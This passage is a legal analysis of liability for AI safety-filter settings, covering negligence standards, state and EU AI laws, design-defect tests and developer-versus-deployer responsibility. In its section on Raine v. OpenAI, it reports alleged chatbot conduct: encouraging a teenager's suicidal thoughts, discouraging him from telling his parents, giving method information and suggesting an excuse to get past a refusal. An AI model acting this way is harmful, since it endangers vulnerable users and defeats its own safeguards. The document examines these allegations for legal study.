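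The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that the reasonable-care standard works well when a community shares norms, and less well when opinion is deeply divided. He points to ordinary software, where long efforts to define reasonable development practices have failed and there is little evidence that any approach is obviously safer than another. The NIST framework lists broad values such as safety, privacy and fairness, but states that experts do not agree on how to measure them. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025), Choi concludes that people who want NIST compliance to shield companies from liability are wrong to trust the agency's frameworks for that purpose, because the recent ones disavow concrete metrics and outcomes.

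He suggests that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better. Under this standard, the jury decides only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs. It cannot find the custom itself unreasonable, so the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* does not apply. The custom can include a minority school of thought. A deployer could then defend a loose threshold by calling experts to say that a recognised group of practitioners would have chosen it, though a practice that everyone in the field rejects would still be negligent. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, AI builders may face far greater liability under ordinary reasonable care.

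Choi is less pessimistic about AI than about software. In *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), he observes that builders of modern AI use a fairly narrow range of methods and can measure error rates, so tests give a court more objective evidence of care than it could get for ordinary software. He favours strict liability for now because he thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI. Later, he would apply ordinary reasonable care where experts can agree on a baseline, and the professional standard where they cannot.

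Others think a baseline is already forming. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points to emerging industry standards for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But these standards are procedural, and a company could follow all of them and still not know where to set its filter.

Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will defer to AI engineers as they do to doctors. They found no strong parallel to medical deference in the cases they examined, and AI engineers have no licensing body to discipline them. Sharma (2025) argues that a new standard of care would probably not change how people build AI unless the field also became a true profession, with institutions to govern itself.

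Some proposals try to avoid relying on shared practice. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts check whether an AI agent has specific features for interacting with people, which judges and juries can do without machine learning expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a test by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone doing the same task, human or machine. That might work for driving, but it is harder to apply to a self-harm filter because it is unclear who else does the same task or how much harm they cause.

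Choi's objection seems stronger for building a model than for choosing a threshold. The tug trade was also divided about radios, but Hand did not need it to agree because he could see that a radio was cheap and would have protected the barges. A court can compare two thresholds in a similar way if someone has measured what each one catches and flags. The hardest disagreement is about how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss. Engineers have no special expertise in that, which is, if anything, a reason to leave the question to a jury.

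The NIST framework may also help plaintiffs more than Choi's criticism suggests. It says organisations should resolve tradeoffs in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". It calls for realistic test sets, measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and continued testing or monitoring after launch. If a company will not or cannot measure a risk, the framework tells it to document that. A deployer that never estimated its false negative rate and cannot say why it chose its threshold has not followed the framework, even though the framework gives no number. NIST is now revising the text, so the parties may have to establish which version applied at the time.

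It is too early to say how much weight courts will give the framework. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, asserts that courts already use the framework to define the standard of care. But the negligence cases it cites involve a school district and a cruise line, and they show only that courts admit industry standards in general. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts have so far adopted few AI standards.

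### When a statute sets the standard

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute can prove a breach of the standard of care without any argument about what was reasonable. The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. The textbook example is *Martin v. Herzog* (New York, 1920), where someone drove at night without the lights the law required.

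The violation must also be logically connected to the carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (New York, 1926), a practitioner without a medical licence injured a patient, and the appeal court held that the missing licence did not show that the treatment was careless. Many AI statutes may raise the same difficulty. A company's failure to publish a legally required safety plan, for example, does not show that its filter was too loose. A law requiring chatbots to show a crisis line to anyone who mentions suicide would be different, because showing the crisis line is itself a precaution.

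Obeying a statute does not normally protect a company from a negligence claim, since the statute sets only a minimum. Legislatures can make exceptions. Michigan once made federal approval of a drug an almost complete defence for its maker, and some states presume that a product is not defective if it meets certain federal standards. A plaintiff can sometimes rebut that presumption, as in *Toyota v. Reavis* (Texas, 2021), with evidence that the federal safety standard was inadequate to protect the public.

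A few American AI laws give some protection to companies that follow a recognised framework. According to Fryc, Texas gives developers and deployers a defence if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. The defence applies to actions that the state attorney general brings under the Texas AI act, so it does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

Colorado's AI Act originally went further by requiring deployers to have a risk-management programme in line with NIST or a similar framework, and by giving companies that complied a defence against the state attorney general. Fryc reports that a state working group then proposed removing the references to outside standards, so the original defence may no longer exist.

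Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and protect deployers from product liability suits if they adopt a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards. The bills would protect even a deployer that has a good process but chose a bad threshold, which seems generous when the framework leaves that choice to the deployer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to large developers of the most advanced models. It requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028. California's SB 53 already requires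 published frameworks. None of these laws specifies where an ordinary deployer must set a filter. They may affect negligence cases mainly by producing incident reports and audits that plaintiffs can try to use.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating settings. Article 26 requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and policing, to follow the provider's instructions. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the instructions for a face-matching system specify a 99% threshold for police work, ignoring that threshold could break the law in the EU, but in the United States it would only be evidence of carelessness.

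These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows officially recognised standards. Hurwitz and Lu caution that this presumption concerns compliance with the Act, and that its effect on a claim for damages will depend on each country's law.

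### A company's own policies

Because outside standards are vague, the most specific standard in a case may be one the defendant wrote. In *Negligence & AI*, a lawyer's advice to companies, Och (2026) warns that plaintiffs can present a company's stated commitment to best practices as a duty it imposed on itself and then failed to meet.

A company's own policy can count against it as evidence of what it thought was careful. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (Massachusetts, 2006), a truck reversed into a police officer and killed him. The company's safety policy required its trucks to have back-up alarms, and this one had none. The state's highest court allowed the jury to treat the breach of the policy as evidence of negligence, and upheld the company's conviction for vehicular homicide. A chatbot company would have a similar problem if its policy required a person to review every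 self-harm alert within an hour, but nobody was on duty at night.

A plaintiff can also argue that the policy created a new legal duty, but this is harder to establish. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts usually want proof that the promise increased the risk or that someone relied on it. In a 2017 case against the seed company Syngenta, a federal court refused to find such a duty in an industry policy that the company had allegedly undertaken to follow, though the plaintiffs had suffered only financial losses.

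Och advises companies against writing nothing down to be safe, and recommends policies that are realistic, graded by risk and carried out. Without a policy, a company also has little evidence to show a jury that anyone thought about the danger. But it seems unwise to write "zero tolerance for harmful content" in a policy when the filter is set to Medium.

### Records that show care

A court may judge a threshold years after the company chose it, when the model has changed and the engineers have left. The most useful record from before the choice is a test of at least two settings on messages like those the product receives, with the false alarms and misses for each. A short note should say who decided, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. In *Boykin*, foot-traffic studies gave the transport department this kind of record.

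Records from after launch matter because, as NIST warns, risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. A deployer can have someone read samples of the conversations its filter passed, and record what they found and what the company changed. Och adds version histories, audit trails and proof of human review. For filters, the log should also show which setting applied to each conversation and what score the message received, because both bear on causation. The FTC included testing and monitoring in the safeguards it demanded of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

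A company's safety records can be used against it. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to AI, and argues that a company with safety logs and risk assessments available has a duty to act on them. A file showing the same type of miss every month, with no response, would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff. A company can also be liable for failing to look. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* held the tug owner liable even though it did not know about the storm, because it could have received a warning on a cheap radio.

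Some companies may also worry that tightening a filter after an accident amounts to admitting that the old setting was careless. American evidence rules reduce this risk, because a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence. The plaintiff may still use it to show that the stricter setting was feasible if the company disputes that, but a deployer would find this difficult to dispute if the vendor already offered the setting.

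## Can a filter setting be a product defect?

California's rule excluding evidence of later safety improvements does not apply to strict product liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the state's Supreme Court let a plaintiff show that a vehicle maker had later switched to a stronger metal for the part he blamed for his accident. Federal courts exclude such evidence even in strict liability cases.

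Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a company that chose its threshold carefully may still be liable. In design defect cases, strict liability often differs little from negligence, because courts weigh the design's dangers against the alternatives. But the plaintiff must prove different things, and in California the company bears the burden of proof on some issues.

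### Two tests of a design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (California, 1978), Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on uneven ground when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms and a roll bar, among other things. The jury found for the defendants after the judge told it that a defective design had to be unreasonably dangerous for the product's intended use. The Supreme Court of California reversed and gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect.

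Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and its drawbacks for the product and its users. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The court gave manufacturers this burden because they know far more than an injured customer about feasibility and cost.

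Many other states follow section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, or a similar rule. To show that a design is defective in those states, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

The consumer-expectations test doesn't suit a threshold very well. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California restricted it to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience. People expect that a homework app will not encourage a child to hurt himself, but hardly anyone has an expectation about whether its self-harm filter should block at medium or high severity. A plaintiff might therefore use this test for what the product did, and the risk-utility test for the setting that allowed it.

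Proving a safer alternative design is often the expensive part of a risk-utility case, because the plaintiff has to pay an expert to devise one and show that it would work. With a filter, the vendor may already offer a stricter setting, and selecting it would have cost almost nothing. The company can still argue that the stricter setting would have made the product worse, because false alarms count against the alternative.

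The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good figures. In the earlier invented example, the answer depended on whether a false alarm cost $2 or $10. If neither side can establish that figure, the plaintiff may lose under section 2(b), but the company may lose under *Barker*. *Barker* also lets the jury judge the design with hindsight, so evidence of what the company knew when it chose the setting is less helpful to its defense.

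A setting that nobody intended, such as a filter that a company forgot to switch from detecting to blocking, might even be a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's own design. A plaintiff could argue this and would then not need to show an alternative design. The argument is untested, and a court may well reject it. The category developed for flaws such as a cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch, whereas a wrong configuration usually affects every user.

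### Is a chatbot a product?

These tests apply only to products, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) questions whether software is a product. Section 19 of the same Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way.

Courts have been reluctant to impose strict liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when picking wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the information in the book as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product too. A chatbot's filter seems closer to the compass, although its answers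 resemble the information in the book.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Middle District of Florida, 2025), Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service. Judge Anne Conway similarly treated the app as a product where Megan Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in its conversations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) attributes this result to the complaint's focus on specific design features, including the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of any way for users to exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

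That reasoning would cover a filter that was missing or too loose. But it comes from a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and no higher court has reviewed it. The judge refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

Federal social media litigation produced a more detailed method. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (Northern District of California, 2023), thousands of families and school districts allege that social media platforms addicted and harmed children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also ruling on a motion to dismiss, declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product. She considered whether each challenged feature resembled a tangible product or was closer to ideas and expression. She found that parental controls, for example, resembled the childproof locks on medicine bottles. On this approach,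 an age gate or an alert to parents is probably a product feature. A filter that blocks certain words is harder to classify because it is a mechanism for controlling expression.

In California's state-court social media litigation, *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court sustained the companies' demurrer to the product claims but allowed a negligence claim to continue. She reasoned that the platforms were not tangible or closely comparable to tangible things, and that jurors could not easily weigh risks against benefits when it was unclear what functions a social media site needs. She also thought the companies were more accurately described as engaging in a course of conduct through their algorithms than as selling an item.

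*K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first of these cases to reach a verdict, therefore went to the jury without product claims. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The verdict covers one plaintiff, and lawyers were planning the second and third test trials in August 2026, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Still, it shows that plaintiffs can win a case about software design even if the court refuses to call the software a product.

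Other California trial judges have gone both ways. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. In a tentative ruling the same year in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) found that at the pleading stage the plaintiffs only had to allege, not prove, that the Uber app was a product. The same ruling notes that a California trial court's written decision has no value as precedent, so none of these decisions binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases. National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings in those cases call ChatGPT "a software-based service". The label should matter less in the European Union, because its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

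Assessing each feature separately seems the better method for safety settings because it focuses on the mechanism that failed. But Judge Kuhl's point about conduct is partly persuasive. A loader's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas a company can change a filter for every user overnight. Choosing to leave the filter loose for another month looks more like careless behaviour than a flaw in a product, and negligence law already covers careless behaviour.

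### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The account below comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, and no court has found its allegations true.

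Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started to confide in it. The Raines allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his mother, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a farewell note. They blame GPT-4o, the model he used, and trace its behaviour partly to changes in OpenAI's written rules for how ChatGPT should respond.

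| Date | Rule on self-harm, as the Raines allege it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for self-harm content, with an answer such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources, but do not change or quit the conversation |
| February 2025 | Self-harm leaves the list of disallowed content and moves to a section on taking extra care in risky situations |

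The Raines describe these changes as the deliberate removal of a safeguard to keep users engaged. They say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

The rules the Raines quote also support a milder reading. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which doesn't include every conversation about suicide. The Raines also acknowledge that the February 2025 rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI could therefore argue that its rules were sound and that the model failed to follow them. That argument would help more against a charge of deliberate indifference than against a claim of design defect, since a product that often fails to follow its safety instructions may need some other safeguard.

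The Raines allege that another safeguard, OpenAI's moderation system, was already giving every message a probability score for self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam's messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The Raines say that nothing ever stopped a conversation, alerted his parents or brought in a person.

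On these figures, the threshold was hardly the problem, since even a loose one of 90% would have triggered some response 23 times. The Raines object that a detection apparently had no consequence, as if a company had left its filter in detect mode. (A later section covers whether a flag creates a separate duty to act.) The scoring also had a serious gap, because Adam's final photograph, which the Raines say plainly showed the danger he was in, scored 0%. No threshold would have caught it, so their case depends on the earlier flags or on a system that considers a conversation as a whole.

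The Raines also criticise how OpenAI tested the model. They infer from the report OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI wrote the same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The Raines base part of their separate failure-to-warn claim on this weakness, arguing that parents should have been told about it.

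They point to copyright as evidence of an alternative design. ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal and, they argue, chose not to use one where lives were at risk. This is good evidence that refusals were feasible. It is weaker evidence that they were desirable, because a person who cannot get a book's text loses little, while a suicidal person whom a chatbot abruptly cuts off may be worse off. ChatGPT also only declines a request in the copyright example, which is less drastic than ending the conversation, as they say it should have done for Adam.

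A more moderate alternative design may be easier to defend. In a September 2025 letter, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the user needs, and directing the user to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. The letter came after Adam's death but could still help show that such a design was possible. Under *Ault*, the Raines may also be able to use as evidence the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after they sued.

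The Raines plead both of California's tests. They argue that an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to befriend a minor and then help him harm himself, which jurors could probably judge without an expert. They also argue that the dangers outweighed the benefits, and under *Barker* OpenAI would have to disprove this. As product liability law traditionally requires, they allege that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's exclusive control. That allegation is awkward because ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI manages.

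### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers pointed to messages in which Adam described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and wrote that he had asked people for help and they had ignored him. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

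OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The 100 referrals may help both sides. They suggest that ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, and OpenAI can present them as a working safeguard. But they also suggest that the system detected the danger more than 100 times, and the Raines allege that it then continued the conversation. A jury would need to read the exchanges around those referrals, because giving a hotline number followed by harmful information is different from seriously trying to get someone help.

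The earlier history is relevant to causation but does not settle it, because in California a defect need only be a substantial factor in the harm. A product can therefore cause the death of someone who was already at risk. The Raines would have to show that a firmer response would probably have changed what happened.

### The coordinated cases

*Raine* is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), in which one judge handles similar suits from several California counties. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve cases on February 3, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order paused any challenge to the complaints until a trial judge for the coordinated cases was in place. One of the twelve concerns a woman whose son killed her, which raises the question of whether duties extend to people who never used the product.

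Tech Justice Law added three suits to the group in October, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on December 1. No ruling on a demurrer seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the court has apparently not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product, let alone whether it was defective.

### Misuse by the user

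Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI's answer lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes of Adam's death. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

The important word in OpenAI's list is "unforeseeable". In *Barker*, the court rejected a jury instruction that focused on intended use, and California requires a design to be safe enough for foreseeable uses too, including foreseeable misuse. OpenAI would struggle to show that it could not foresee suicidal users, because it had written rules on how ChatGPT should answer them. A breach of the terms of use does not make the conduct unforeseeable, since companies often prohibit things because they expect people to do them.

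Misuse may have more effect on damages. California juries can reduce an award in a strict liability case to reflect the user's share of the fault, so a company might argue that the user deliberately bypassed its filter. The Raines, however, allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the excuse that Adam then used to get past a refusal.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have often used it to defeat claims about their users' posts.

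Section 230 immunity fits a chatbot less well, because the developer's own model writes the answers. The statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. A developer could reply that the model only recombines other people's writing in response to the user's prompt. This argument seems weak when the model composes new advice for one person, though it may be stronger when a chatbot repeats a web page.

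A company that deploys another firm's model might have a better argument, because the developer is someone else. But if the company wrote the system instructions, a court could find that it helped create the answer.

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a feature instead of content. *Lemmon v. Snap* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died in a car that had reached 123 miles per hour, and their parents alleged that the filter encouraged speeding. On a motion to dismiss, the court let the negligent design claim proceed because it was about Snap's own product and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

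The statute also protects services that block material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Where that protection applies, users will find it hard to sue over false alarms, so fear of such suits would be a poor reason for a loose setting.

### The First Amendment

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech. Because the case settled, she will probably never decide that question.

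A company could also argue that its choice of setting is expressive. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform can engage in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A company that tunes a filter to reflect its values might claim the same protection. A company that never looked at the setting would have a harder time making this argument, because leaving a default in place without considering it expresses very little.

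How much this defence matters probably depends on the alternative the plaintiff proposes. If she argues that the filter should have blocked certain answers, a judgment in her favour would penalise the company for delivering particular words, even if her lawyers call the problem a design defect. If she argues for an age check or an alert to a human reviewer, the company could still let adults discuss whatever they liked. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to prefer those alternatives, even where a stricter filter would have been simpler.

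### Tracing an answer to a design choice

An engineer can often trace a fault in an ordinary program to a line of code, because the program does what its programmers wrote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others. National Law Review quotes him and suggests that the usual arguments about alternative designs may not fit such products.

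The Raines face this difficulty in their claims about OpenAI's written rules. They match Adam's conversations to the rules step by step, from acknowledging his feelings to keeping him talking, but the resemblance does not prove that the rules produced the model's answers. The model might have given similar answers under the 2022 rules.

If the company still has the model, experts could test this by replaying the conversation many times under each version of the rules and counting how often the harmful answer appears. If it appeared in 60 of 100 runs under the newer rules and 5 of 100 under the older ones, the plaintiff would have good evidence that the change mattered, even though nobody could explain any individual run. Rules that shape a model through training are harder to compare, because the experts would need a version of the model trained on the older rules.

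A separate filter makes this part of the plaintiff's case much easier to prove, because she only has to show that a different setting would have blocked the answer, regardless of why the model wrote it.

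## Who answers for a setting: the developer that offered it or the deployer that chose it?

A plaintiff who has shown that a different setting would have blocked a harmful answer must then decide whom to blame for the setting. Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework helper for ten-year-olds on another firm's model. The developer supplies the model with its adjustable filters off, the tutoring company never looks at them, and a child comes to harm. The developer will argue that the tutoring company knew who its users were and could have turned the filters on, while the tutoring company will argue that it used the product as supplied.

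No appeals court seems to have decided whether the developer or the deployer of an AI system answers for a safety setting. But manufacturers and their customers have disputed much the same question for decades over guards and alarms on machines, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has developed fairly detailed rules for it. These are mainly product liability rules, so they apply directly only where a court treats the AI system as a product. Courts in other states can also reject them, and New Jersey's courts started with a different rule.

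### The buyer that declined the safer option

In September 1988, a reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's parking yard. The bus manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse, but her employer had declined it because the yard was in a residential area and the neighbours might complain about the noise. The employer told drivers to sound their horns instead.

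The New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999) held that the manufacturer was not liable. Under its rule, a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety device if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the device is available.
2. There are normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
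3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the device, given how it plans to use the product.

The court reasoned that such a buyer is better placed than the manufacturer to decide. A deployer that reads the developer's guide, tests two filter levels on its own traffic and picks the looser one resembles the bus company. The tutoring company does not, because nobody there looked at the settings. In a 2021 appeal reported by New York Courts, an employer testified that he "didn't know" he could have bought a reversing alarm for his truck, which was enough to put the first condition in dispute. A developer with a confusing settings menu could face the same problem.

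The sellers' motion failed on the second condition in *Passante v. Agway Consumer Prods., Inc.* (2009), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. Samuel Passante was standing on the hinged lip of a ramp between a loading dock and a truck when the truck pulled away and he fell. His employer had declined a device that locks trucks to the dock. But in its sales brochure, the manufacturer called the gap a "Danger Zone" and warned that trucks could creep forward even with their wheels chocked. The court let the design claim continue because the sellers had not shown that the ramp had normal uses in which it was reasonably safe without the lock.

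Judge Smith dissented. He treated the brochure as ordinary sales enthusiasm and pointed out that even the cheapest lock would have raised the ramp's price by more than half. A developer could hardly argue about price if its stricter filter costs nothing extra. AI developers also publish far more about their products' dangers than most machine makers do. If a developer's own tests show that its model often gives dangerous answers to distressed teenagers when the filter is off, a plaintiff can use those results as Passante used the brochure.

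Deployers often pass a product on to members of the public, whom they can't supervise as an employer supervises its drivers. The New York Court of Appeals considered a similar arrangement in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019). Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days, and a tree came through its open cab and crushed him. The loader cost about $22,000, and the rental company had not bought an optional door kit for $800 to $1,000. A lower appeals court had held that the *Scarangella* rule never protects a manufacturer that sells to a rental company, because rental companies don't control how customers use the machine.

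The Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial. It held that control is relevant but not decisive, since a rental company may know its customers well and can refuse to rent for the wrong job. It also noted that rental companies have a reason to care about their customers' safety, because customers can sue them. The court did not decide that the manufacturer met the three conditions. Judge Rivera, dissenting, thought that the renter was best placed to weigh the risk, and there was no proof that he knew about the door kit.

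Under the majority's view, an AI developer can use this defence even though strangers use the deployer's product. But the rental company's employees testified that they asked each customer about the job. The deployer of a chatbot that anyone can open with an email address makes no such check, so it may know much less about what its users will do.

### The buyer that turned the protection off

A deployer that lowers a filter goes further than one that declines an optional safeguard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (New York Court of Appeals, 1980), a factory cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the safety gate of a plastic moulding machine so that it could make beads on a continuous string. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks, got his hand caught in the machine through the hole.

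The manufacturer knew that this customer cut holes in its gates. Its staff had seen the holes, and it had written to complain while refusing to change its design. The dissenting judge cited testimony that either of two modifications, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, would have made the $28,000 machine safe for making beads. The court still dismissed the case, holding that a manufacturer must sell a safe product but is not responsible if someone later destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable that was.

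*Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), a later case from the New York Court of Appeals, fits most lowered filters better than *Robinson* does. It concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court refused to end the case before trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without the guard. A deployer that picks a lower level from the developer's menu is likewise using the product as the developer designed it. *Robinson* seems closer to a deployer that downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

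*Lopez* does not by itself make the developer liable, because the plaintiff must still prove that the product was not reasonably safe as sold. The developer can also rely on *Scarangella*, and that defense is stronger when the deployer turned a filter down than when it left the default untouched, because a deployer that lowered the setting plainly knew that the stricter level existed.

The deployer may argue that it had to turn the filter down because the filter was unusable. The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Hoover v. New Holland N. Am., Inc.* (2014) gives that argument some support. A farmer removed the plastic shield from a post-hole digger after it had broken several times, and did not buy a $40 replacement. He lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost her arm when her jacket caught in it. The court upheld a verdict against the distributor and the retailer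 because the jury could find that the shield was badly designed.

By analogy, a self-harm filter may itself be defective if it blocks so many harmless messages that customers predictably switch it off. To argue this, a deployer would need records of those false alarms, and it should be able to explain why it switched the filter off instead of lowering it one level.

A developer may have a duty to warn against removing a safeguard, even when the deployer is to blame for removing it. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old, lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer, a grocery store, removed the guard. The machine carried no warning against using it without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even where the buyer's modification rules out a claim of defective design.

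The case then went back to a federal appeal court, which upheld the manufacturer's liability. The court reasoned that even if everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous, a worker may not know that a guard exists. It compared a warning about the guard to a road sign on a steep hill, because a driver can see the hill but may not know about a flatter road. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, criticise the decision, partly because the court let the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident even though Liriano couldn't read English.

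For a filter, the developer could use the settings menu to warn that the filter is off and state which level suits a service for children. This would cost very little, but the warning would reach the deployer's engineer rather than the child, so the plaintiff would have to show that the engineer would probably have acted on it.

Developers may have a stronger duty to warn customers who tell them their plans. In a New York appeal published by FindLaw, a manufacturer had learned that a customer planned to disable its machine's safety devices, and the court left for trial whether the manufacturer had warned the customer adequately. A developer that requires customers to apply before switching off a filter, as Microsoft does, similarly learns about their plans. If it approves an application without asking who the users are, it may be in a worse position in court than if it had no approval process.

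Juries can blame both companies. In these cases they divided the fault as follows.

| Case | Maker and sellers | Machine's owner | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robinson* | 40% | 60% | The Court of Appeals dismissed the case |
| *Liriano* | 5% | 95% | A second jury put a third of the fault on Liriano |
| *Hoover* | 67% | 30%, plus 3% for the stepfather | The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict |
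| *Fasolas* | 50% | 50% | The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial for the maker and distributor |

Workers' compensation law usually stops injured employees from suing their employers, so in several of these cases the plaintiff could sue only the maker or seller. Users of a chatbot can normally sue the deployer too. Courts may therefore be more willing to excuse a developer, since the victim would still have someone to sue.

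### The default that nobody changed

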